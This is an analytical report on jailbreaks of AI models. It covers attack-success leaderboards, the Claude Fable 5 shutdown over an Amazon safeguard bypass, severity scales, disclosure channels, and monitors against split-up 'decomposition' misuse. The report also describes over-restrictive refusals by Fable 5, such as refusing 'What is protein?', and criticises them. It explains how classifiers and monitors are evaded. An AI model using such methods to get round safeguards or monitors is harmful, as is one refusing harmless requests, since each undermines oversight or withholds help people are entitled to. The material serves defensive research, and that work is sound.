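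Human skill also affects Gray Swan's figures. In its November 2026 contest, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models. 2.8% of the attempts succeeded, and only about a quarter of the participants had any success. Attack success rates ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced a Safety Index on December 1. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes how the index combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to refusals. Without the second part, a model that refused everything would rank first. Refusing a question about sake would lower a product's score on this index but not on FAR.AI's leaderboard. The index so far includes only common adversarial techniques, so it is better suited to choosing a product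 for ordinary business use than to estimating what a skilled attacker could get from one.

The comparison also tests proprietary models through their makers' own services but runs open-weight models without any safety classifiers. This fairly represents what an attacker who downloads a model would face, but it could mislead a customer who uses the same model through a provider that adds filters.

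### Whether the "successful" answers would work

A model can comply with a request and still give wrong instructions. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) took answers that four public benchmarks had labelled as successful jailbreaks and checked whether they were correct. Their method splits an answer into steps, searches the web for evidence on each one, checks whether the steps are in a workable order, and scores how far somebody could follow them.

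| Benchmark | Answers labelled successful | Rejected by the new check |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 51 | 51.0% |
| WildGuardMix | 49 | 34.7% |
| GPTFuzz | 68 | 22.1% |
| JailbreakQR | 77 | 0% |

Over all four benchmarks, the check rejected 58 of 245 answers, or about 24%. In these cases two ways of grading disagreed, and no expert decided which was right. When Wu and colleagues gave the new check 154 answers in which models deliberately deceived the user with false information, it accepted 42%, compared with 57% for the best older method. The true share of unworkable answers in these benchmarks could therefore be higher than 24%, although the check may also have rejected some correct answers.

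FAR.AI's grader requires more detail than many benchmarks do, but it doesn't check accuracy either. Its lists of expected details came from the jailbroken DeepSeek model's answers, so an answer could earn credit for repeating DeepSeek's mistakes. The people who labelled the 600 answers were not subject experts and judged only whether an answer was specific enough for an expert to assess.

If half of the answers from Grok and Gemini were wrong, which is close to the worst result in the table, a jailbreak that got answers to 75% of requests would get correct answers to about 37%. That would hinder a novice far more than an expert, who could discard the bad answers and ask again. The comparison between companies would hardly change, because FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for two models and none for the others.

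Jailbreaks can also make a model less capable, as Anthropic found with two attacks on Claude Opus 4. The size of this effect in current models is disputed. Cognitive Revolution cites research from ETH Zurich in which jailbreaking reduced accuracy by up to 92% on mathematics that a model had learned to refuse, but also newer work at Anthropic that found almost no loss in recent frontier models. Gleave concludes that developers should not rely on this loss for safety. This seems right, because an attacker can look for a jailbreak that reduces capability less.

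For some subjects, a wrong answer is still a safeguard failure. Wu and colleagues give the example of chemical and biological weapons, where a model that attempts to answer has broken its policy even if the instructions wouldn't work. A company deciding what to fix should count those answers, but anyone estimating how much the product helps an attacker should leave most of them out.

### Moving to a weaker model

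An attacker who fails to break Claude can try Grok. If several models are capable enough for the task, the attacker needs to break only the one that costs least to break, so making the strongest model ten times harder to break may do nothing for public safety. Raising the cost of breaking Grok from $58 to $278 would make it equal to Gemini's, and attackers would respond to any further increase by switching to Gemini.

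How much safeguards help depends on how capable a model the attacker needs. Almost any model can write a simple phishing message, so attackers have many alternatives. A difficult scientific or hacking project may need one of the best models, and then strong safeguards on a few products can make a real difference until less protected models catch up.

Open-weight models limit that period. In May 2026, FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which refused every direct request about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. FAR.AI then tried three attacks through DeepSeek's own API (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, *Security Stress Test*, 2026).

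| Attack | Attacker's time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model, unchanged | 15 minutes | 100% |
| First attack developed for the test | 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Second attack developed for the test | 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. FAR.AI later relied on that ability when it used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write harmful requests and grading lists for the leaderboard.

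The closed models' progress may achieve little on its own, as the biology results show. Biology was the only domain in which random search broke none of the four products on the leaderboard, yet DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards failed on biological weapons almost every time. An attacker who switched to DeepSeek would lose some capability but would not have to get past Google's or Anthropic's filters.

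DeepSeek could add filters to its API, but it can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. Those users can also alter the model itself, and Davies says developers have made much less progress against that kind of attack. Gleave reports that FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break a frontier open-weight model. FAR.AI left these models out of the first leaderboard while it worked out a fair standard for them, and it has promised to add a section.

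For open-weight models, the protection has to be in place before release. Gleave favours removing dangerous material from the data used in the first stage of training, so that a jailbreak has less to extract. OpenAI has done this with its open-weight model gpt-oss. Gleave says few developers have followed because the first stage is the most expensive and nobody wants to interfere with it. FAR.AI estimates that it could test the approach for about $100,000 per training run on a small model and about $2 million on a much larger one.

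## The Amazon report on Claude Fable 5 and the dispute over severity

In June 2026, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released two days earlier. The government responded with export controls, and Anthropic switched the model off for every customer for more than two weeks. Anthropic and the officials disagreed about how serious the bypass was. There was no agreed scale for judging severity, but Anthropic has since proposed one.

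### What testers found before the launch

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on June 9. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic advertised its cybersecurity capabilities as the strongest of any model. Fable 5 went to the general public, so its safeguards had to keep those capabilities away from criminals. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards.

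Outside testers attacked the safeguards first. ITPro quotes a company statement that a bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Quartz (2026) reports Anthropic's broader claim that the US government, UK AISI and other organisations spent thousands of hours red-teaming without finding one.

UK AISI nevertheless developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports this from Anthropic's disclosures at launch. The jailbreak fits Anthropic's claim only if it worked on too few kinds of request to count as universal. CNAS also reports that the institute had found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

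The bounty's thousand hours without a success also don't rule out many universal jailbreaks being found after release. If testers would find them at a steady rate, zero finds in 1,000 hours shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about three per 1,000 hours. People with similar skills could easily spend 10,000 hours attacking a popular public product, and at the upper limit of that range they would find about 30. Anthropic's headline claims covered only universal jailbreaks, and the bypass that caused the shutdown was much narrower.

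### From release to shutdown

Fable 5 was available for less than four days. On Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department used national security export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model (Fortune, 2026). The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m., according to the company's announcement, quoted in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026). Users lost access at about 10 p.m.

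Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Its identity checks covered only some customers, and a driving licence doesn't normally state the holder's nationality. The order was also poorly matched to the problem, because an American criminal could have used the bypass as easily as a foreign one.

Much of what the public knows about that week comes from anonymous sources in Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. The table separates their accounts from the official statements.

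| | Official statements | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Governments often seek its advice on security risks, and it doesn't share the details. | It called officials on Thursday night with a report that it had reached parts of Mythos that threatened national security. |
| US government | A "highly credible trusted partner" had reported a jailbreak. | Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. The company showed a "lack of seriousness". |
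| Anthropic | The order gave no specifics. The company knew of a potential narrow jailbreak, supported only by "verbal evidence". | Officials phoned at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. |

The anonymous accounts are hard to reconcile. One source told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the bypass or pause access. Anthropic could have paused access immediately, but it could hardly have fixed a bypass it knew only from a verbal description.

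The number of bypasses is also unclear. CNAS writes that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model. Axios reports only that at least five other companies called officials, and Anthropic's later account mentions only Amazon's research. Amazon probably took its findings seriously, because it is a major investor in Anthropic and had money to lose from a shutdown, but that doesn't show the findings were severe.

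### Weaker models, same vulnerabilities

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers prompted Fable 5 in a way that led it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on less capable models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 (from the Chinese company Moonshot) could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight of the less capable models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had unlocked only routine defensive work and none of the abilities unique to Mythos.

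Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and reached a similar view. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report.

The officials were more concerned about the model than about these particular vulnerabilities. One told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. On this view, any way around the safeguards is alarming if the model is dangerous enough, because the next person to use it may ask for something worse.

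Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the answers in the report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about what other people could have done with the technique. To settle that, Anthropic would have to apply the technique to vulnerabilities that only Mythos 5 can find and see whether Fable 5 found them too. Its post does not describe such a test. The post also does not explain whether the weaker models had to search as much code as Fable 5 or were shown where to look, which would have made their task far easier.

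### The safety margin

Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 also depends on how it separates permitted requests from forbidden ones. In a post after the model's return, it sorted cybersecurity requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find | Block until the company can limit access to trusted users |
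| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates | Allow |

Anthropic blocks many low-risk requests on purpose and calls this its safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

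A developer can guard against some jailbreaks by leaving a margin, which means blocking requests that score somewhat below the harmful range. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier scores each request's danger from 0 to 100 and that harmful requests score above 70. If the developer blocks only scores above 70, an attacker can get a request that scores 75 through by rewording it to score 65. If the developer blocks everything above 40, the reworded request still fails. A trick that lowers scores by ten points then unblocks only requests that originally scored between 40 and 50, most of which were harmless. However, the developer also refuses honest customers whose requests score between 40 and 70, and the margin does not stop a trick that lowers a score from 90 to 20.

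Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak by how far they reach past the margin:

- A minor jailbreak unblocks requests inside the margin, and sometimes ambiguous ones, but not the core harmful behaviours.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks a specific harmful behaviour. Anthropic usually rates its severity as low to moderate, because the attacker can do little else with it.
- A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviours.

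On June 30, Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then as minor. For most of what Amazon found, this follows from Anthropic's categories, because other models could find the same vulnerabilities. The exploit code is harder to class as minor, because Anthropic lists exploit development as a high-risk use and writes that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Its exception for vulnerabilities that other models can find does not extend to exploits that they can write. By the company's own list, the answer containing the exploit code seems to have gone beyond the margin, though it probably did no harm.

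### A repair that blocks one technique

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier on the behaviour described in the Amazon report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic expects the occasional answer that gets through to be too vague to help an attacker. Blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities, so some customers may still get the help they asked for.

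The government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day.

The 99% figure applies to the technique as Amazon reported it. A deliberate adversarial user would change the technique, as UK AISI expected attackers to do after OpenAI's repairs to GPT-5.6. A more useful test would give red-teamers the original bypass and measure how long they take to get the same behaviour again by any method. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in July, but it used a fixed set of attacks and was not looking for narrow bypasses.

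Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but it does not give a rate. Even a small increase would be noticeable. If the classifier wrongly blocked one more request in every 500, a programmer who sent 100 a day would have an extra request blocked about once every five working days.

Fable 5 was already unusually strict. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* illustrates the model's filters with the question "What is protein?" In *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, DeepLearning.AI reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 93% to 56% when refusals counted as wrong answers. These examples mostly concern the science filters, but they show how much usefulness Anthropic was willing to give up.

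The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards before and after the repair. Anthropic writes that CAISI's researchers agree that both versions are "extraordinarily strong". The company's post gives no hours, success rates or test conditions, so this favourable second-hand opinion can't be compared with the results of other exercises. The opinion is also awkward for the government, because it suggests that the department's own experts, at least after examining the product, did not share the alarm behind its order.

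### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic's proposed Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS) is meant to give companies and governments common terms for such a dispute. The company drafted it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. An assessor works through these steps:

1. Score the capability gain, meaning how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The highest score, 4, is for help that matches an expert's work or significantly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. If the gain is zero, the assessor stops and rates the finding CJS-0.
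2. Score the breadth, or how many targets and kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability gets 0.
3. Score the ease of weaponization, or how little effort and skill with language models someone who already knows the technique needs to produce a working attack.
4. Score the discoverability. A public technique gets full marks. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0.
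5. Add the scores and convert the total into a level: none (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4).
6. Decide whether to raise the level. The assessor may not lower it.

An assessor might raise the severity level if a single answer is very dangerous, if the developer has no quick fix, or if the jailbreak is worse when combined with another that is still open. Unreliable answers reduce the capability gain, because an attacker must already be an expert to pick out the few that work.

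A technique that unlocks nothing is harmless even if anyone can find and use it, so simply adding the four scores would overrate it. Scoring avoids this by stopping when the gain is zero. In other cases, addition makes sense if each point multiplies the risk. If every point tripled the risk, for example, two extra points on any combination of axes would mean nine times the risk. Anthropic intends the levels to work roughly this way, with each several times more serious than the one below.

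### Log4Shell, then and now

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a critical vulnerability in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and used it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been high. If the technique worked only on this vulnerability and the finder kept it secret, it would have scored 0 for breadth and discoverability, so the total might have been modest. But an assessor could have raised the level, because Anthropic gives a new critical flaw in widely deployed software as an example of an answer severe enough by itself to justify doing so.

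If someone jailbreaks a current model and gets the same answer, the finding is CJS-0. Every scanner can already detect Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the assessor stops at the first step. Because the same output can score differently at different times, a severity score needs a date, and a company that finds a serious jailbreak can't assume that an old assessment of a similar one still holds.

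By this logic the Amazon finding would also be CJS-0, if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in the report. But nobody could have known that on the evening of June 12, because testers have to reproduce the bypass and run the same tasks on other models to score the capability gain. Anthropic's review with the government and Amazon took about two weeks. The scale would help in the next emergency only if testers could do that work in hours.

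When severity is measured against other available tools, a jailbreak's score falls if a competitor releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, because the jailbreak then adds less to what attackers can do. The lower score is correct as an estimate of added risk, since attackers can switch to the weaker product. But this measure is less attractive as a standard for companies, because one careless developer would make everybody else's failures look minor.

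CNAS proposes a different set of axes: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Three of them largely overlap with Anthropic's four. The new one, depth, records whether a jailbreak works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or an extended agentic task. This seems worth adding for hacking, where an attack can take many steps. UK AISI needed hours to jailbreak Fable 5 in single exchanges but days to do so in agentic tasks, a difference that Anthropic's axes capture only indirectly.

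Software security has long used a shared severity scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that AI companies need one too because, as with software vulnerabilities, they will never eliminate jailbreaks and have to decide which to fix first. On November 10, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style system that rates jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria correspond closely to the first three of Anthropic's axes. The important difference is that the Forum is an industry body and can ask its members to use the same scale, although those members are the companies whose products would be rated.

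### Developers as their own examiners

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) object that developers grade the severity of their own failures, often by criteria outsiders cannot see. Companies like to announce that their models withstood outside testing, which gives them a reason to grade leniently. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself, and Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers.

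A published scale addresses part of the objection because outsiders can apply the same criteria and challenge the result. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's draft for that reason. The rule against lowering a score also stops a company from calculating a high level and then finding reasons to report a lower one.

But the rule takes effect only after someone has scored the axes, and a company that scores the first axis, capability gain, as zero never has to consider the rest. The company also chooses which weaker models to compare and how much help to give them. In the Fable 5 case, the company under investigation ran the comparison that cleared it. The discoverability axis also gives the company an incentive to keep the finder of a jailbreak quiet, because the jailbreak scores lower while the finder is silent.

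People outside the company have biases too. A researcher who wants a reward or attention has reason to exaggerate, and Axios describes the June order as part of a long-running battle between the administration and Anthropic. Handing the grading to the government would therefore not guarantee a neutral result. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that an independent expert hear appeals. A company could overrule the expert only with its leaders' approval, and it would have to count each such case in published statistics. This would take few resources and would show whether a company regularly grades itself more generously than outsiders would.

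Companies also choose which level to report. In its documentation for the later Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic states that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, which does not rule out high-severity ones. The company also reports that the new model has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had "at launch", so the comparison excludes the false positives that the July repair added.

### Where a finder can report

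Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that most researchers have no adequate way to report a jailbreak to the developer. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. Google refers people to the feedback buttons in its products, where they can't describe their method and aren't promised a reply. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the company now called SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. The only reply was automated.

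Legal fears may explain some of this silence. A company that records a danger and fails to fix it gives future plaintiffs evidence of negligence. Researchers also face legal risk, because testing for harmful answers can violate a product's terms of use, and the usual legal protections for security research may not cover jailbreaks.

OpenAI and Anthropic accept reports about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons only through their confidential bounties. Anthropic's confidentiality agreement covers even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed. A participant who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may not be free to warn the other companies. Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign such an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

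Anthropic's HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which it started after the shutdown, is much more open. Anyone can submit a finding without a confidentiality agreement, publish it once they have agreed the timing with the company, and report it to other developers. The programme doesn't pay, so it relies on people submitting findings out of goodwill or a wish for recognition.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since the government had just forced Anthropic to take cyber jailbreaks seriously. Another possible explanation is that some secrecy is more justified for biology and chemistry, because a software company can fix a vulnerability that a leak exposes, but nobody can make published weapon instructions harmless again. That is a reason to keep prompts and answers secret, but not to stop a researcher from revealing, after the repair, that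 a jailbreak existed and how long the company took to fix it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want agreements to allow this disclosure, along with reports to governments and other affected developers.

In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive and grade reports, notify every affected company and the government at the same time, and publish statistics on repair times. Researchers would keep quiet for a limited period and then be free to publish. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988. FLARE-AI, a tool university researchers released in July 2026, already sends reports about AI systems into the center's process, though it relies on developers to take part.

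A clearinghouse might have changed the events of June. If Amazon's written report had reached Anthropic and the government at the same time, Anthropic could have started reproducing the bypass on Thursday night. Anthropic has since set up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. It promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak is in the most severe class.

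### Government tests before the next release

The US government took part in red-teaming Fable 5 before the launch. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had told officials the release date several times and that they had not objected. Officials then learned of the bypass from another company two days after the release. Earlier access would not have prevented this unless the testers had looked for narrow bypasses and everyone had agreed beforehand how serious a bypass had to be to stop a release.

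Anthropic has promised designated government partners earlier access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It has also promised to assign technical staff to help the testers, provide computing power, report significant jailbreaks quickly and let the government test each fix. The commitments are voluntary, and Anthropic decides which models qualify. They have not widened access for every government tester, since Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release.

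CNAS would give the main role to CAISI and the National Security Agency. The two agencies would meet developers every month and run a permanent process for handling new jailbreaks. They would reproduce each attack and its variants, try it on other companies' models, and match the response to the severity. A minor bypass might need only a repair, while a worse one could justify restricting the model to verified users or, as a last resort, taking it offline, the step the government went almost straight to in June.

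For now, developers have to guess what officials will accept. An administration official told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration, and another person familiar with the matter called this "a de-facto licensing regime". Anthropic wants the rules written into regulation and applied equally to all frontier developers. A published rule would at least have to state what a tester must demonstrate before the government can take a product off the market, and how soon the developer can bring it back.

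## Misuse that no single request reveals

Anthropic assessed the Amazon bypass by working out what each answer gave an attacker. That method finds nothing if an adversarial user splits a harmful project into requests that other people send every day for good reasons.

Suppose a library protects publishers by limiting visitors to photocopying one chapter of a book per visit. A reader can copy a twelve-chapter book in twelve visits, and a librarian who considers only the current visit will approve every copy. Refusing all copies would stop this reader, but also the many students who need a single chapter. If the library records what each cardholder has copied, the librarian can refuse the later chapters. The reader may then borrow friends' cards, so the librarian also has to compare records across cards. But twelve students on the same course could leave the same record without any of them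 wanting the whole book.

Researchers call it a decomposition attack when a user splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. A defence is stateful if it remembers earlier requests and uses them to judge new ones. Refusal training and most safety classifiers work within one conversation, so on their own they cannot connect requests made in separate conversations.

### A benchmark for split projects

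In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured how much such a project gains from a well-protected model and how easily a defender can spot it. Older test questions suited neither purpose, because weak open-weight models could already answer many of them and well-protected models didn't refuse others. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered over 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a leading test of hazardous knowledge, without refusing.

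The researchers therefore made new multiple-choice questions in four steps:

1. GPT-4.1 rewrote WMDP questions to make them more harmful.
2. The researchers kept questions on which GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 agreed about the answer, which left 4,042.
3. They kept those that Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet refused, which left 1,227.
4. They kept only those that weaker open-weight models got wrong in at least four of five runs.

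Fifty biology questions remained, and the same process produced 15 on cybersecurity. The correct answers were determined by agreement between three models instead of by an expert, so some may be mistakes that all three share.

The simulated adversary has a weak model without safeguards and ordinary access to a strong, protected one. It can send the strong model up to 12 requests per question, while the weak model plans and draws the conclusion. The researchers measure uplift as the share of questions the adversary gets right this way minus the share the weak model gets right alone. The table gives the share of biology questions answered correctly for five of the seven protected models.

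| Protected model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreak methods | Split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

GPT-5 shows the problem most clearly, because it resisted the jailbreaks well but still helped with the parts. The adversary's score of 50.6% overstates what it learned, since guessing among four options scores 25% on average. If the adversary guessed whenever the parts didn't give it the answer, it learned the answers to only about a third of the questions.

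The uplift also depends on the free model the adversary starts with. The main test used the small Qwen2.5-7B, which scored little better than chance on its own. The much larger Qwen2.5-72B scored 68% alone and 78% with GPT-5's help. Qwen3-235B scored 73% either way, although a Qwen3 model had helped to select the questions, which may have inflated its scores. An adversary with a good enough open-weight model has little reason to split up a project and send the pieces to a protected model. The gains on the cybersecurity questions were smaller, partly because the protected models refused fewer of them.

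### Judging the user instead of the request

Brown and colleagues then compared defences. They started with Llama Guard, an open safety model that classifies one request at a time, and trained a second version on examples of these attacks. They also built a stateful defence by giving the detector a memory of each user's requests.

The simplest memory holds only the most recent requests. It works when half of a user's requests are harmful but fails when few are, because harmless ones fill the space. The researchers' better version keeps the 30 most suspicious-looking requests from the user's whole history. A language model then reads those 30 together and decides whether to block the user.

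The scores below are AUC values. An AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

| Detector | One request at a time | With the user's 30 most suspicious requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, as published | 0.60 | not reported |
| Llama Guard, trained on the attacks | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3-70B, a larger general model | 0.71 | 0.86 |

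Memory helped the larger model far more, presumably because seeing how 30 requests fit together takes more reasoning than recognising one bad request.

Both detectors raised a discouraging number of false alarms when the researchers set them to catch 90% of the harmful cases. When one request in 100 was harmful, 13.0% of flags were correct with memory and only 1.5% without it. When one request in 4,000 was harmful, 17.4% of flags were correct with memory and almost none without it. The detector with memory therefore handles thinly spread harmful requests well, but more than four in five of its flags were still wrong.

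The paper reports these wrong flags as a false-positive rate, but the figure is their share of all flags. The paper does not give the share of harmless users who were flagged. The harmless users in the test were also unusually hard to recognize as harmless, because their requests came from ordinary WMDP questions about hazardous biology, which most real customers never ask about.

### Keeping a checklist for each account

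A monitor can also record what an account has obtained. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) had experts list the components that each kind of attack requires. After every session, a language model reads the assistant's answers and identifies which components they supplied. The monitor adds these to a permanent list for that user ID and flags the user when the list includes a set fraction of the components for any attack. It ignores the user's explanations, which are easy to invent. Harmless sessions add few components to the list and repeated sessions add none, so neither hides what the user already has.

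In tests on nine models and two forbidden tasks, attackers succeeded 18.7% of the time on average when they sent the whole task in one message, and 37.4% when they split it across separate sessions. Some models, including GPT-5.4, were no easier to misuse this way.

The researchers tested three monitors on 336 scenarios. A monitor that judged each session separately caught 44.6% of the attacks, one that reviewed the 20 most suspicious messages caught 72.0%, and the checklist caught 75.0%. The published scores imply that about 95% of the checklist's flags were correct, but the test set was balanced between attacks and harmless use. If exactly half the scenarios were harmless, the checklist flagged about 3.6% of the harmless ones, roughly twice as many as the monitor that judged each session separately. The checklist finds only attacks that an expert has already broken down, and the simulated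 attackers stayed on one account and did not adapt.

A monitor also has to act at the right time. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, collected about 6,200 simulated transcripts of AI agents and marked the point where each agent first committed to something harmful and the point where it carried out the user's goal. When allowed to flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts, most monitors caught between 78% and 96% of the split projects. But even the best monitor raised its first flag between the two marked points in only half of these projects. Most of the other flags came too early, often during preparatory steps that did no harm themselves.

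On most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions also flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations in which the agent had refused as soon as the harmful step came up. These flags are false alarms if the monitor's job is to stop the agent, but they may be useful for account-level monitoring because the refused request is still evidence about the customer. According to the paper, the results don't show how well monitors withstand an intentional adversary.

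Better detection within a session also helps. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe on the model's activations that carries information forward from earlier messages. With a threshold chosen to flag at most 5% of a set of difficult harmless sessions, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model reading the text. At the 5% limit, a security professional whose work resembled those sessions could expect a false alarm in about one session in 20.

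### Comparing different accounts

If a user spreads a project over several accounts, each account's checklist will contain only part of it. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts through payment details, devices or IP addresses. A monitor can also look for requests that seem to belong together, whoever sent them.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, took this approach to hacking. Their monitor handles each request as follows:

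1. An ordinary monitor scores how suspicious the request is.
2. The system turns the text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and adds it to the group of earlier requests it most resembles.
3. If the request itself or its group looks suspicious enough, a language model reads the most suspicious examples from the group and decides whether to allow the request.

Few requests reach the last step, so about 99% of traffic has almost no delay. The researchers hid attacks in simulated traffic and compared the system with the ordinary monitor alone.

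| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attack campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Cross-account | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The cross-account monitor also caught attacks earlier. At a more sensitive setting, which refused 4.3% of harmless conversations, the attacks that took longest to detect completed about 25 harmful steps before detection, down from about 37.

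Six red-teamers then spent two months attacking the monitor. They could see its scores and groupings, and they made more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user IDs. They found that it sometimes put parts of one project into different groups, and that ambiguous examples stayed in its memory and caused false alarms. The researchers changed the design to reduce both problems. The exercise also showed that the monitor catches ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reuse variations of the same prompt on different accounts. However, the researchers do not think the monitor solves the problem, because someone who works hard enough at disguising the parts of a project can still get some of them through.

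Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) designed the TwinGate system for traffic with no account information, so it relies entirely on the content of requests. They trained it to recognise when differently worded requests serve the same harmful aim. It interrupted over 76% of harmful projects while blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests.

That result depends on what the harmless users were asking about. TwinGate's test took their requests from general collections of instructions and chats. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test that included harmless users who needed the same pieces of help as the attacker. All ten defences tested, including an adapted TwinGate, either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many harmless requests.

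The library has the same difficulty with its twelve students. Its records are identical whether or not somebody later puts the chapters together, so the librarian cannot find out by analyzing them. Sun and colleagues conclude that the defender needs other information or controls, such as reliable links between identities, ways to make new ones harder to create, or some control over how people use the answers. Identity checks and limits on resold access may therefore do more against this kind of misuse than a better classifier.

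### What a flag is worth

Even a much more accurate monitor would produce mostly false alarms, because malicious accounts are rare. Suppose that one account in 100,000 is malicious, and that a monitor flags 90% of those and 0.1% of the rest. At a company with 10 million accounts, it would flag 90 of the 100 malicious accounts and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 1 flag in 112 would be correct.

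In general, if *π* is the share of accounts that are malicious, *r* the share of those that the monitor catches and *f* the share of harmless accounts it flags, then

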